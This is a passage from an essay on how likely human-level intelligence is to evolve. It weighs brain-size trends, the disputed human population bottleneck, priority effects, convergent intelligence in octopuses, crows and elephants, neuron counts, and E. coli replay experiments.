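Smaller islands also give some evidence. Charuchandra's *Image of the Day* describes a study in which researchers compared 11,554 brains from 1,931 bird species and found that birds on oceanic islands had larger brains than their mainland relatives. In *Island life is a smart decision*, the researchers explain that they expected this because colonists must find new kinds of food and can't leave when conditions get worse. Isolation may therefore favor somewhat larger brains, though none of those birds is close to human-level intelligence.

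The number of trials is also small. If we count South America, Australia, Madagascar and New Zealand, and give each about 50 million years of isolation before people arrived, we get 200 million years of trials. If human-level intelligence took 200 million years on average to evolve on one landmass, the chance of seeing no cases would still be 37 percent. The chance would fall to 5 percent only if the average wait were about 67 million years. The test is good evidence against Drake's view that intelligence soon appears wherever there are complex animals. But it can't rule out an average wait of 200 million years, which is short compared with the billion or so years that Earth has left.

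Lineweaver also notes that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years and octopuses have been evolving separately for about 600 million, yet neither has built a telescope. But both live in water, a serious obstacle to technology. Mussini adds that octopuses have been clever for far less than 600 million years, since their elaborate brains probably evolved long after the first cephalopods.

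### A driven trend or a wider range

The largest brains can get larger over time even if evolution doesn't favor larger brains in general. In a driven trend, lineages gain brain size more often than they lose it, so the typical animal's brain gets larger and small-brained animals become rarer. But the maximum can also rise through random drift, which is how Mussini explains the late arrival of intelligence.

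That explanation depends heavily on the number of lineages growing. Suppose the logarithm of each lineage's EQ takes a random walk, with variance σ² per million years. After *t* million years, the highest value among *N* independent lineages will have risen by roughly σ√(2*t* ln *N*). If *N* is fixed, this rise grows only with the square root of time. If *N* grows exponentially at rate *r*, ln *N* is *rt* and the rise becomes σ*t*√(2*r*), which is proportional to time, so the highest EQ itself grows exponentially.

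The palaeontologist Dale Russell fitted such a curve in 1983. As Mussini reports it, the highest EQ on Earth *t* million years ago follows ln EQ = 0.0135 × (531 − *t*) − 6.23, so it doubled about every 51 million years. The curve gives a maximum of only 2.6 for today, well below the EQs of dolphins and humans, so the recent rise was faster than the curve predicts. The good fit before that doesn't prove the change was random, because a driven trend could also be exponential. To tell the two apart, we have to look at whole groups, not just the species with the highest EQs.

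These are some of the changes Mussini describes:

| Lineage | Early relative brain size | Later relative brain size |
|---|---|---|
| Whales and dolphins | 0.47 in the ancestor they shared with hippos | 1.4 in the ancestor of living whales; 4–5 in dolphins |
| Elephants | 0.2 in *Moeritherium*, 35 million years ago | About ten times as much in living elephants |
| Monkeys of the Americas | About 1 | 3–4 in capuchins and spider monkeys |
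| Monkeys and apes of Africa and Asia | About 1 | 3–4 in most apes |

The monkey and ape figures use a version of EQ that corrects for shared ancestry, so they aren't exactly comparable with the rest. The growth came in bursts. Early whales lived fully in the sea for millions of years with hardly any change in EQ. Their EQ then jumped about 35 million years ago, and again in the ancestors of dolphins 15 to 20 million years ago. Relative brain size shrank in some extinct relatives of elephants.

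Mammals evolved bigger bodies soon after the dinosaurs went extinct, but according to the work Mussini cites, widespread growth in relative brain size began only about 10 million years later. Relative brain size then increased in several groups, which looks more like selection than chance. In some relatives of dolphins, brains grew faster over the past 10 million years than human ancestors' brains did. Selection probably drove separate trends in several groups whose ways of life favored bigger brains, rather than one general trend. Most species, including nearly all insects and fish, did well without bigger brains.

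### The hominin record

The best evidence for a driven trend comes from hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. *Australopithecus* had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres three million years ago, and people today average about 1,350. In between, according to studies that Mussini cites, brains grew in parallel in archaic human populations on different continents, both within species and from one species to the next. This parallel growth would be surprising if brains were as likely to shrink as to grow.

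Brain size increased slowly, though, by an average of 0.3 cubic centimetres per thousand years. That is less than a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation, while brain size among healthy people today varies by hundreds of cubic centimetres. Strong selection for larger brains could have produced the whole increase far sooner. Selection was therefore weak or intermittent, or the disadvantages of a bigger brain nearly cancelled the benefits most of the time.

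Hominin brains did not all grow larger. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain of roughly 460 to 610 cubic centimetres and was still alive around 300,000 years ago. The anthropologist John Hawks cites that date as a sign of how varied African hominins then were. *Homo floresiensis*, on the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of a little over 400 cubic centimetres and survived until perhaps 60,000 years ago. Researchers disagree about whether its ancestors' brains shrank on the island or had always been small. Either way, upright walking and free hands didn't guarantee a large brain, and small-brained hominins survived for a long time alongside larger-brained relatives.

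Some geneticists think the human lineage barely survived. Hu, Hao and colleagues analyzed the genomes of 3,154 living people (*Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, 2023). They concluded that human ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for 117,000 years. The total population would have been larger, since this figure covers only those who passed on their genes (Natural History Museum, *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*). Hu and colleagues linked the crash to a gap in the fossil record and suggested that a new species arose at about the same time.

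The method, FitCoal, uses a tally called the site frequency spectrum, which counts how many sampled genomes carry the newer variant at each place where people's DNA differs. Past population sizes affect how many variants are rare and how many are common, so FitCoal searches for the population history whose expected tally best matches the real one. But the tally discards most of the information in the genomes, and quite different histories can produce nearly the same tally.

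Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, showed that FitCoal could infer a bottleneck that never happened. They used another program, mushi, to find a history with only a mild decline that produces almost the same tally as the severe bottleneck. They then simulated 216 sets of chromosomes under the mild history and tried to recover it. Two methods that use more of the DNA sequence got roughly the right answer. FitCoal inferred a sharp bottleneck, even though they gave it the exact expected tally to rule out sampling noise.

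They also noticed a problem in the original result. Non-Africans and the African groups closest to them separated less than 100,000 years ago, so both had the same ancestors 900,000 years ago. A population crash at that time should appear in the genomes of both. But as Popular Archaeology reports, FitCoal detected the bottleneck directly in all 10 African populations and only weakly in the 40 non-African ones. Separately, *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans* (Cousins and Durvasula, 2025) found that a model of a single interbreeding population fits the genetic data better without the bottleneck.

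FitCoal's developers replied in July 2026, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026). They ran ten billion simulations as a benchmark. FitCoal's estimates matched it in 194 of 215 categories, while mushi's were off by a factor of about 100. When they simulated genomes with a severe bottleneck, FitCoal detected it but mushi didn't. They also report no significant difference between the bottlenecks in African and non-African populations.

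This only partly answers the criticism, which was that FitCoal finds a bottleneck when there wasn't one. Showing that it detects real bottlenecks doesn't address that. Errors in mushi would matter if they affected the tally that Deng and colleagues gave FitCoal. A better test would be to simulate histories without a bottleneck in an independent program and count how often FitCoal reports one.

Other methods find a much milder decline in roughly this period. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* assumed a sudden drop from 100,000 breeding individuals to 10,000 and estimated that it happened 980,000 years ago. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* reconstructed a decline between 2 million and 500,000 years ago in all four populations it examined. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025)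 proposed that human ancestors split into two populations about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago, with a strong bottleneck in the larger one soon after the split. That bottleneck would be more than half a million years too early to match a near-extinction 930,000 years ago. A smaller population in the Early to Middle Pleistocene is plausible, but the near-extinction is not well established.

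If the bottleneck did happen, it would show that *Homo sapiens* was fragile, but we could infer less from it about human-level intelligence. The archaeologist Nick Ashton and the anthropologist Chris Stringer, quoted in Popular Archaeology, think that humans were probably widespread inside and outside Africa at the time. The populations that survived might have continued to evolve in a similar direction. But many researchers place the last common ancestor of modern humans and Neanderthals around the time of the bottleneck, so an extinction then could have removed both of the largest-brained lineages.

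### Why a trait might appear only once

Only one living species has human-level intelligence. The obvious explanation is that such intelligence is unlikely to evolve. Another possibility is a priority effect, in which the first lineage to acquire an innovation occupies the niche and keeps others from evolving it. The first lineage may also destroy the conditions in which the innovation arose, which Mills and colleagues call "pulling up the ladder". For example, oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began. Human-level intelligence may also have evolved several times, and the evidence of the other cases may have been lost.

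Bacteria provide an example of a priority effect. They evolved two unrelated ways of living on light, one based on chlorophyll and the other on retinal, a relative of vitamin A. One uses light more efficiently and the other uses the cell's protein more efficiently, so neither can take over the whole niche. Mills and colleagues favor the interpretation that each system prevents others of its own kind from getting started. On this view, living on light evolved only twice because there was room for only two ways of doing it.

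In 2006, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij examined whether innovations that seem to have arisen only once might have arisen repeatedly, with the evidence since lost. According to Mills and colleagues, he found that these innovations were significantly more likely to be over 540 million years old than those known to have arisen repeatedly. He also looked at more recent repeated innovations, such as the shell tooth that some predatory sea snails use to attack prey. Between 50 and 75 percent of the lineages that acquired them and left fossils had five species or fewer. Groups that small can easily die out, so an innovation that evolved many times a billion years ago might now look unique. Vermeij added that if two ancient lineages acquired a trait at about the same time, later mutations could make it impossible to tell them apart by their genes.

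An evolutionary event may look unique only because the other lineages in which it happened died out without a trace. Land plants and most algae owe their photosynthesis to a single ancient merger between a complex cell and a bacterium. Biologists long treated that merger as unique, until they realized that the ancestors of an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about the second merger.

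The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler argued that when a trait built by many genes disappears, the descendants of the species that had it should still carry traces of it. A lineage that died out has no descendants to carry them. But Vermeij's age pattern also fits priority effects, since the oldest innovations have had the longest time to spread and shut out rivals.

Lost evidence better explains why complex cells seem to have evolved only once than why human intelligence does. Human-level intelligence is recent, and in vertebrates it would probably leave large skulls behind. Priority effects, in which the first species to evolve a trait prevents others from evolving it, can only work after that first species has appeared. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and has dominated most continents for much less time. Our presence may explain why no rival exists now, but it can't explain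 why none appeared during the previous 400 million years. Lineweaver makes a similar point when he asks who occupied the supposed intelligence niche 500 million years ago.

The fact that humans are the only technological species today is weak evidence that intelligence is improbable. If such species evolved once every 50 million years on average, the chance that a second would appear within 300,000 years of the first would be about 0.6 percent. The first species able to wonder about this would almost certainly find itself alone, just as it would if such species evolved once every 50 billion years. Evidence that intelligence is improbable has to come from the long time that passed before humans evolved.

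### Neanderthals

Neanderthals, who lived until recently, may have been a second case. They split from our lineage more than 430,000 years ago, and some had brains of over 1,400 cubic centimetres, as large as ours. Mussini reports that archaeologists have found tools made from several parts, worked bone, traces of fire, ornaments and possibly decorative patterns at their sites. Before modern humans spread out of Africa, the two species left broadly similar archaeological remains. Only modern humans are known to have made representational art, which became widespread around 40,000 years ago. Nobody knows whether Neanderthals would have built cities if left alone, but *Homo sapiens* also went without cities for most of its history.

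Neanderthals disappeared soon after modern humans spread into their territory. Researchers still debate whether we drove them out, but if we did, their extinction is a clear example of a priority effect.

Neanderthals are poor evidence that human intelligence evolved twice independently. Their common ancestor with us was already a large-brained, tool-making hominin, so most of the evolution toward human intelligence happened before the split. The lineages also didn't stay separate. Hawks, in *Did Levallois tools make Neanderthals human?*, argues that genes from Africa contributed to the change from early to later Neanderthals. At most, Neanderthals show that the last steps toward human intelligence were easy for a hominin. We can learn little from them about how often other animals would reach our common ancestor's level of intelligence.

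### An earlier civilization

The most extreme case of lost evidence would be an industrial civilization that another species built millions of years ago without leaving any trace we would recognize. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank considered this possibility, which they called the "Silurian hypothesis", in 2019. Three hundred years of industry would span only a few millimetres of mud on much of the deep-sea floor, and most cities would erode or be buried. Mills and colleagues, who include Frank, suggest that geologists might find no evidence, or mistake the chemical traces for natural ones.

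Mussini proposes testing whether an earlier technological species existed by looking for fossils of its relatives, which wouldn't require finding traces of its civilization. Such a species would have had ancestors and cousins, and these should show brains getting larger over millions of years, as hominins do. The fossil record misses most species but captures taxonomic families fairly well, so it should include some of these relatives. He finds no plausible candidates outside the ancestry of today's intelligent animals.

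The most popular candidates are troodontids, small birdlike dinosaurs. In 1982, Russell and the model-maker Ron Séguin imagined them evolving into upright, big-headed "dinosauroids". Troodontids had the largest brains relative to body size of any dinosaurs apart from birds, but only about as large as those of ostriches and chickens by that measure. Flying reptiles had lower EQs than any living bird, and the dolphin-shaped ichthyosaurs had brains of reptilian size and structure. Among the early relatives of mammals, the brainiest was probably *Kawingasaurus*, a burrower that lived 255 million years ago. Its EQ of 0.52 was three times that of its relatives but well below the average for mammals today, and it used the extra brain mainly to find its way underground. Frank once suggested mammals of the Palaeocene, just after the dinosaurs died out, but mammals' bodies were then growing faster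 than their brains.

Mussini concludes that humans are very probably the first technological species on Earth. His test is convincing for vertebrates, provided that a civilization needs large brains. It would be less likely to detect soft-bodied animals, which rarely fossilize. One researcher has proposed that a giant octopus-like creature arranged ichthyosaur bones into artwork more than 200 million years ago. Mussini rejects the idea because the bones have much simpler explanations and cephalopods with the necessary abilities don't seem to have evolved by then.

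## Intelligence in animals that evolved it separately

Several living animals that are only distantly related to humans do well enough on tests of intelligence to suggest that it evolved more than once. Simon Conway Morris cites such cases as evidence for his view that something like a human was bound to appear.

### Conway Morris's case

Very few of the bodies and behaviors that evolution could produce would work, so unrelated lineages keep evolving the same ones. Conway Morris (2003) collected many examples in *Life's Solution*, including spiders and insects that separately evolved silk for catching prey. He also applies the idea to minds. The University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET so where is he* quotes him as expecting intelligent life in any zone that neither boils nor freezes, "because intelligence is convergent".

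The argument fails if one early step was a fluke, however common convergence is. Conway Morris replied in *Evolution* (2010) that the great transitions mostly reused existing parts. Sponges have no nerves, for example, but they make many of the proteins that nerve cells use to receive signals. Plants make acetylcholine, which carries signals between nerve cells in animals, and some bacteria independently evolved the sodium channels that nerves need to fire.

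Mass extinctions could also have changed the course of evolution, but Conway Morris (2022), in *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence*, argues that they only speed up what was going to happen. He thinks that if the asteroid had missed Earth, a cooling climate would have favored warm-blooded mammals over dinosaurs, and tool-making primates or something like them would have appeared about 50 million years later than they did. His claim is hard to test, though South America's long-isolated monkeys never produced a technological species.

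The biologist Jerry Coyne, in *Does evolutionary convergence prove God* (2011), objects that human intelligence is not an example of convergence, since it evolved only once, like the elephant's trunk. He also suspects a religious motive, which Conway Morris doesn't hide, but that doesn't affect whether the argument works. The objection is a good one, because memory, tool use and learning from others may each have evolved many times without combining as they did in humans.

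If a technological mind needs five such abilities, and each evolves independently in a fifth of the lineages that could have it, about one lineage in 3,000 would get all five. The odds are probably better than that, because the abilities probably don't evolve independently. A good memory, for example, makes learning from others more useful. But we can't estimate how much better the odds are from a list of animals with one or two of the abilities.

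Conway Morris has also changed his emphasis. In a passage from his 2015 book, quoted in Open Letters Monthly's *Book Review*, he called the differences between humans and apes, crows and dolphins "paper thin". By 2022 he thought the gulf was real and that animals don't grasp cause and effect. He still thinks humans were inevitable, but if he is right about animals, their intelligence is much weaker evidence for that. He also finds it paradoxical that no aliens have arrived, though the simplest explanation may be that intelligence evolves less often than he thinks.

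### Why animals outside the human line count for more

All observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, however improbable it was, but they may not find it in animals that evolved it separately, such as crows. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, use this difference to get around the observation selection effect.

They use the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), the rule that you should reason as if you were a random one of the actual observers in your reference class. Their example is echolocation, which human evolution did not require. Suppose echolocation exists on either 1 percent or 100 percent of planets with observers like us, and both possibilities seem equally likely at first. Finding it on Earth makes the second 100 times as likely as the first.

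The same reasoning applies to intelligence in other lineages. Suppose only one suitable lineage in a million gets from a simple nervous system to a mind like a crow's. Our own ancestors must have done it, or we wouldn't be here to ask. But if Earth has had a thousand other suitable lineages, the chance that any of them would do it too was only about one in a thousand. A single clear case outside our lineage is therefore strong evidence that evolving such a mind isn't that hard.

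The separate evolution of intelligence in other animals isn't evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Of the roughly 35 major divisions of animals, most of the strong claims about intelligence concern just two, the ones that include vertebrates and octopuses, although some people argue that bees are intelligent too. The strength of each case as evidence depends on how much the animal inherited from the ancestor it shares with us, and on whether its behavior involves anything like human thought.

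### Octopuses

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses therefore separately evolved almost everything we would call a brain. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms.

In 1992, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one, rewarding them with food and punishing them with a mild electric shock. Untrained octopuses watched four trials from the next tank. When the researchers offered these observers both balls without any reward, they usually attacked the ball of the color they had seen the trained octopus attack.

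That looks like learning by observation, but a simpler explanation is that the attacks drew the watchers' attention to one ball, which they then found more interesting. It is also unclear why octopuses would have evolved to learn from one another, since they mostly live alone and mothers die around when their eggs hatch.

In 2009, Julian Finn, Tom Tregenza and Mark Norman described wild octopuses in Indonesia that carry halves of coconut shells across the seabed. An octopus tucks the shells under its body and walks stiffly on its arms, which is slow and leaves it exposed. Later it climbs inside and pulls the shells around itself. The researchers called this tool use because the shells are only a burden until the octopus hides in them. Watching wild octopuses can't establish whether they are planning for danger or have inherited a habit of carrying shelter from ancestors that used clam shells.

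Octopuses clearly learn quickly and behave flexibly. The evidence that they reason is much thinner.

### Crows and ravens

Birds and mammals have evolved separately for more than 300 million years. In 2002, Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik tested two captive New Caledonian crows, a species that makes tools in the wild. The birds had to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube with either a straight wire or a hooked one. When one bird took the hooked wire, the other, Betty, bent the straight wire into a hook. The researchers then gave her only straight wire, and she bent it and got the food in nine trials out of ten.

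Shulman and Bostrom use Betty the crow as an example of tool-making without prior training. But in 2016, Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught crows of her species often bend flexible plant stems when they make tools. Betty may have applied a natural habit to a new material, which is still impressive but requires less insight than inventing the hook.

Crows have also learned to drop stones into a tube of water to raise floating food. Sarah Jelbert and colleagues (2014) found that New Caledonian crows chose tubes of water over tubes of sand, and objects that sink over objects that float. But the crows failed when the tube with the food was too narrow for stones and a hidden pipe connected it to one of two wider tubes. Corina Logan and colleagues then showed that a crow could solve a modified version, but found no evidence that it inferred the hidden connection.

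Conway Morris goes too far when he concludes from tests of this kind that crows never realize that things happen for a reason. Crows that choose stones that sink are at least partly sensitive to how the task works, and a person who didn't suspect a hidden pipe would also have to use trial and error.

The strongest claims about planning concern ravens. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to open a box of food with a particular stone, then took the box away. Later the birds could choose one object from a tray that held the stone and several useless items. They usually took the stone, even when they had to wait 17 hours for the box, and they did similarly well with a token they could trade for food.

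Jonathan Redshaw and colleagues replied that the ravens might have preferred the stone because it had led to food during training. Johan Lind then simulated an animal that learns only by association, without imagining the future, and got results like the ravens'. The ravens' choices alone therefore don't demonstrate planning, although the simulation doesn't prove that ravens learn this way.

The study of animal minds has a similar problem. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, point out that an experiment can be consistent with mental representation without ruling out other explanations. They write that the field's standards of proof keep changing. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity* suggests combining behavioral evidence with evidence about the animal's brain and how variable its environment is. Crows do well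 by that standard because their brains are unusually rich in neurons.

### Elephants

Elephants and humans last shared an ancestor about 100 million years ago. That ancestor was already a mammal, so an elephant's intelligence is less independent of ours than a crow's or an octopus's.

In 2006, Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss put a large mirror in an enclosure with three Asian elephants and painted a white cross on each elephant's head, where she could see it only in the mirror. They also applied a colorless sham mark to check whether an elephant was reacting to the feel or smell of the paint. One elephant, Happy, repeatedly touched the visible cross with her trunk and ignored the sham mark. The other two didn't pass the test.

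One of the three elephants passed the mirror test, which shows that an elephant can pass but doesn't establish what passing means. Conway Morris argues that nearly all animals that recognize themselves have lived closely with people, who may have changed the animals' behavior. Barton and Barrett note that some fish also use their reflections to guide behavior toward their own bodies. Either self-recognition is more widespread than most people assumed, or the test measures something simpler than self-recognition.

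A cooperation experiment by Plotnik and colleagues (2011) is more convincing. They threaded one rope around a sliding table of food so that two elephants had to pull its ends at once to move the table. If one elephant pulled alone, the rope slid out. The elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a partner, and mostly didn't pull when the partner couldn't reach the other end. They seem to have learned that the partner had to pull too, although waiting could also be a habit that training rewarded.

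Other tests have given conflicting results. Moti Nissani taught elephants to take the lid off a bucket to get food. When he put the lid on the ground beside the open bucket, they kept moving it before reaching for the food, as if they had learned a routine without understanding its purpose. But in 2011, Preston Foerder and colleagues hung food out of reach of a young elephant named Kandula, who eventually rolled a large plastic cube under the food and stood on it.

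Kandula never used the sticks provided. The researchers suggested that holding a stick gets in the way because elephants rely on their trunks to smell and feel for food. If they are right, earlier tests with sticks underestimated elephants because they required them to use a trunk like a hand. This supports Barton and Barrett's view that researchers can't separate an animal's intelligence from its senses and the way it moves.

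### Brain circuits in birds and mammals

Three papers published together in *Science* in February 2025 compared how the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, develops in birds, reptiles and mammals. In mammals the pallium includes the neocortex, a layered sheet of neurons, while in birds most of the pallium is arranged in clusters of neurons. Both arrangements support advanced cognition, and biologists have long argued about whether their circuits evolved from the same ancestral ones.

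Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues traced sensory circuits in chicks, geckos and mice, recording when and where in the embryo their neurons form. If birds and mammals had inherited a circuit from a common ancestor, matching neurons should form in matching places and at similar stages, but they didn't. Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025) compares the result to the wings of birds and bats, which do the same job but develop differently. The University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals* also says the circuits evolved independently.

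In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) compared gene activity in individual cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen other neurons' activity, with mammals and reptiles. Birds also share the excitatory neurons of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. But the excitatory neurons elsewhere in the pallium, which do much of its processing, have diverged. Two regions of the chicken pallium start out with different patterns of gene activity and become more alike as they mature, so similar cells can come from different places even within one brain.

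Nikolai Hecker and colleagues looked instead at enhancers, stretches of DNA that control when genes are active. They trained neural networks to recognize the enhancer patterns of each cell type and then compared chickens with mammals. Inhibitory neurons matched closely, while excitatory neurons varied. However, excitatory neurons in the mesopallium, one part of the chicken pallium, resembled neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

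Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved similar circuits separately, partly from inherited cell types. Similarly, birds and bats evolved wings separately, but both from the forelimbs of a four-legged ancestor. The mesopallium might be an exception, since the resemblance there could come from a common ancestor or from evolution using the same genes twice.

This is strong evidence that complex sensory processing evolved more than once, but weaker evidence that reasoning did. All three teams studied chickens, not crows, and none traced a circuit for planning or making tools.

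### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a faster way to count neurons. She dissolves brain tissue into a liquid of free-floating cell nuclei, stains the nuclei that came from neurons, and counts them in small samples. In 2009, Frederico Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues used the method on the brains of four men and estimated an average of 86 billion neurons, including 16 billion in the cortex.

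Brain size is a poor guide to neuron numbers across groups of mammals. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains do, so a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 35 times as much. In primates, it weighs only about 11 times as much. A typical primate brain of human size should have about 93 billion neurons, close to the actual human figure, whereas a rodent brain of that size should have about 12 billion.

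Birds pack their neurons even more tightly, as Seweryn Olkowicz, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found in 2016. These are rounded figures from her group's counts:

| Animal | Brain mass (grams) | Neurons in the whole brain (billions) | Neurons in the cortex or bird pallium (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
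| Human | 1,500 | 86 | 16 |
| African elephant | 4,600 | 257 | 5.6 |

The raven's pallium has about as many neurons as a capuchin's cortex, though the raven's brain weighs about a quarter as much. Elephants have three times as many neurons as humans, but almost 98 percent of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, perhaps especially that of the trunk.

Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, roughly twice the 16 billion in the human cortex, though their method differed from the one used for the human count. Herculano-Houzel had predicted far fewer for whales. If the higher figure is right, the number of cortical neurons can't by itself explain why humans build technology and whales don't.

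The finding that human brains follow the primate rule removes one possible hard step, because our ancestors did not need a new way to fit neurons into a brain. It doesn't rule out other special steps. Counting neurons requires dissolving the tissue, so the method can't detect a change in how they connect. Humans have perhaps two or three times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, and language or abstract reasoning might come from the extra neurons, new wiring, or both.

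The dense packing of neurons in primate brains could itself have been luck, since a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, would weigh about 35 kilograms. But birds evolved dense packing separately, so it probably wasn't extremely unlikely.

### What the ancestors already had

Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence*, lists three possibilities that are consistent with the existence of clever animals. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once animals have simple nervous systems. The step from an animal like a crow to a human may be hard. Or these animals' common ancestor may, by extraordinary luck, have had a nervous system that was easy to build on.

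Eyes evolved in many lineages, but Shulman and Bostrom note that they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, including PAX6, inherited from a common ancestor. Something that octopuses and crows inherited from their common ancestor may likewise have made their intelligence possible. If that ancestor had it by luck, the luck would be hard to detect because all its descendants would have benefited.

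The more an animal inherited in common with us, the more its intelligence could depend on the same lucky events as ours. Elephants started with a mammal's cortex. Crows started with a forebrain that probably already had all the main divisions of the pallium, according to *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*. Many of its cell types may be older still. *Spatially resolved cell atlas of the teleost telencephalon and deep homology* found close matches between the forebrain cells of a fish and those of salamanders, turtles and songbirds. Octopuses inherited neurons but no comparable forebrain, so they are the best evidence that the vertebrate forebrain wasn't essential for intelligence.

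Neurons themselves might still have been a fluke. Conway Morris's examples from sponges, plants and bacteria make that less likely, because evolution didn't have to invent every component at once. But plants and fungi have had some of those components for more than a billion years and have never evolved a nervous system. Some biologists think that comb jellies, a group of soft-bodied sea animals, evolved neurons separately from other animals, though this is unsettled. If they are right, neurons are much less likely to have been a fluke.

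### Whether other animals' minds could reach human level

An animal may solve some of the same problems as humans, but with methods that can't be extended much further. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to a chess program, which can beat any person at chess but uses methods that don't transfer easily to other tasks. If crow or octopus intelligence has a similar limit, its separate evolution is little evidence of how likely human-level intelligence was to evolve.

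They also describe an obstacle that timing evidence might not reveal. If a kind of nervous system that can't be extended usually appears first, a priority effect could keep better kinds from becoming established. Most planets with animals would then never produce human-level intelligence, even though planets where a better kind came first might produce it without any unusual delay.

Barton and Barrett would object to ranking minds by how close they are to ours, as researchers do when they ask whether crows are feathered apes but never whether apes are wingless crows. *Wonderful Mind* similarly argues that minds can evolve repeatedly without evolution heading toward humans. The objection is fair for much of the evidence for convergence, since testing other animals against a list of human abilities is bound to make them look like partial humans. But whether another lineage could have built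 a technological civilization is still a meaningful question, even if its minds would have worked quite differently.

The number of neurons doesn't seem to rule out human-like intelligence in birds. A raven's brain enlarged to about 190 grams would have as many pallial neurons as a human cortex, if the neurons stayed as densely packed. That is far too heavy for a raven but not obviously too heavy for a large flightless bird. Density would probably fall somewhat as the brain grew, and more neurons might only make a bird better at what ravens already do. No living bird has a brain close to that size, so nobody can test this.

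## Experiments that rerun evolution or change one step

Biologists can test on a small scale how often evolution repeats itself. In a replay experiment, they let identical populations evolve under the same conditions, or restart one population from an earlier stage, and see whether the same traits appear. Other experiments change a single step toward a larger brain by breeding animals for brain size or by giving them pieces of human DNA.

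### Telling chance from history

If identical populations evolve differently in identical environments, the cause must be chance. To test for the effect of history, researchers take founders with different evolutionary pasts, start several populations from each, and put them all in the same new environment. Differences between populations with the same founder are due to chance, while lasting differences between populations with different founders are due to history.

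In 1995, Michael Travisano and colleagues tested how much evolution depends on history in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. They took one cell line from each of 12 populations that had evolved separately on glucose for 2,000 generations. They founded three new populations from each line and grew all 36 on another sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations. The founders had differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but their descendants grew almost equally well. Selection had nearly erased the effect of history on growth. Cell size, which mattered less for growth, still depended on the founder.

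Bacteria suit this work because they breed quickly and survive freezing, so researchers can revive an ancestor and run its evolution again. Even Conway Morris calls this the best approximation to rerunning the tape.

In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) reviewed many replay experiments. Replicate populations usually end up similar in fitness, less similar in their traits, and least similar in their mutations. So the more broadly we define an outcome, the more repeatable it tends to be, which favors Sagan's focus on functional equivalents of humans. But they also concluded that repetition is common among close relatives and becomes less likely as lineages diverge. For example, woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long thin finger.

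### One population in twelve

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations from a single strain of *E. coli*. Every day his laboratory moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid, and every 500 generations it freezes a sample. The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria use up within hours, and much more citrate, which they normally can't use when oxygen is present. They have a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but oxygen keeps the gene switched off.

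After about 31,000 generations, or 15 years, bacteria in one population began to use the citrate. According to the science writer Carl Zimmer, these bacteria made up 0.5 percent of the population at generation 31,500 and 19 percent a thousand generations later, then almost vanished before taking over. The population grew several-fold. No other population had evolved the trait after more than 65,000 generations.

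There were two plausible reasons for the delay. The trait might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations that made the final one more likely or more useful. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested these explanations by reviving cells from different generations. Early and late cells should be equally likely to evolve the trait under the first explanation, while late cells should evolve it more often under the second.

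In the first set of replays, 4 of 72 populations evolved citrate use, and all four came from cells frozen after generation 30,000. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount 2011) reports larger tests that produced no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among another 9 trillion descended from 60 cell lines of the first 15,000 generations. The chance that an early cell would produce a citrate user was therefore probably below about one in six trillion. Earlier mutations raised that chance in later cells, but it remained very low. This makes citrate use contingent in both of Beatty's senses.

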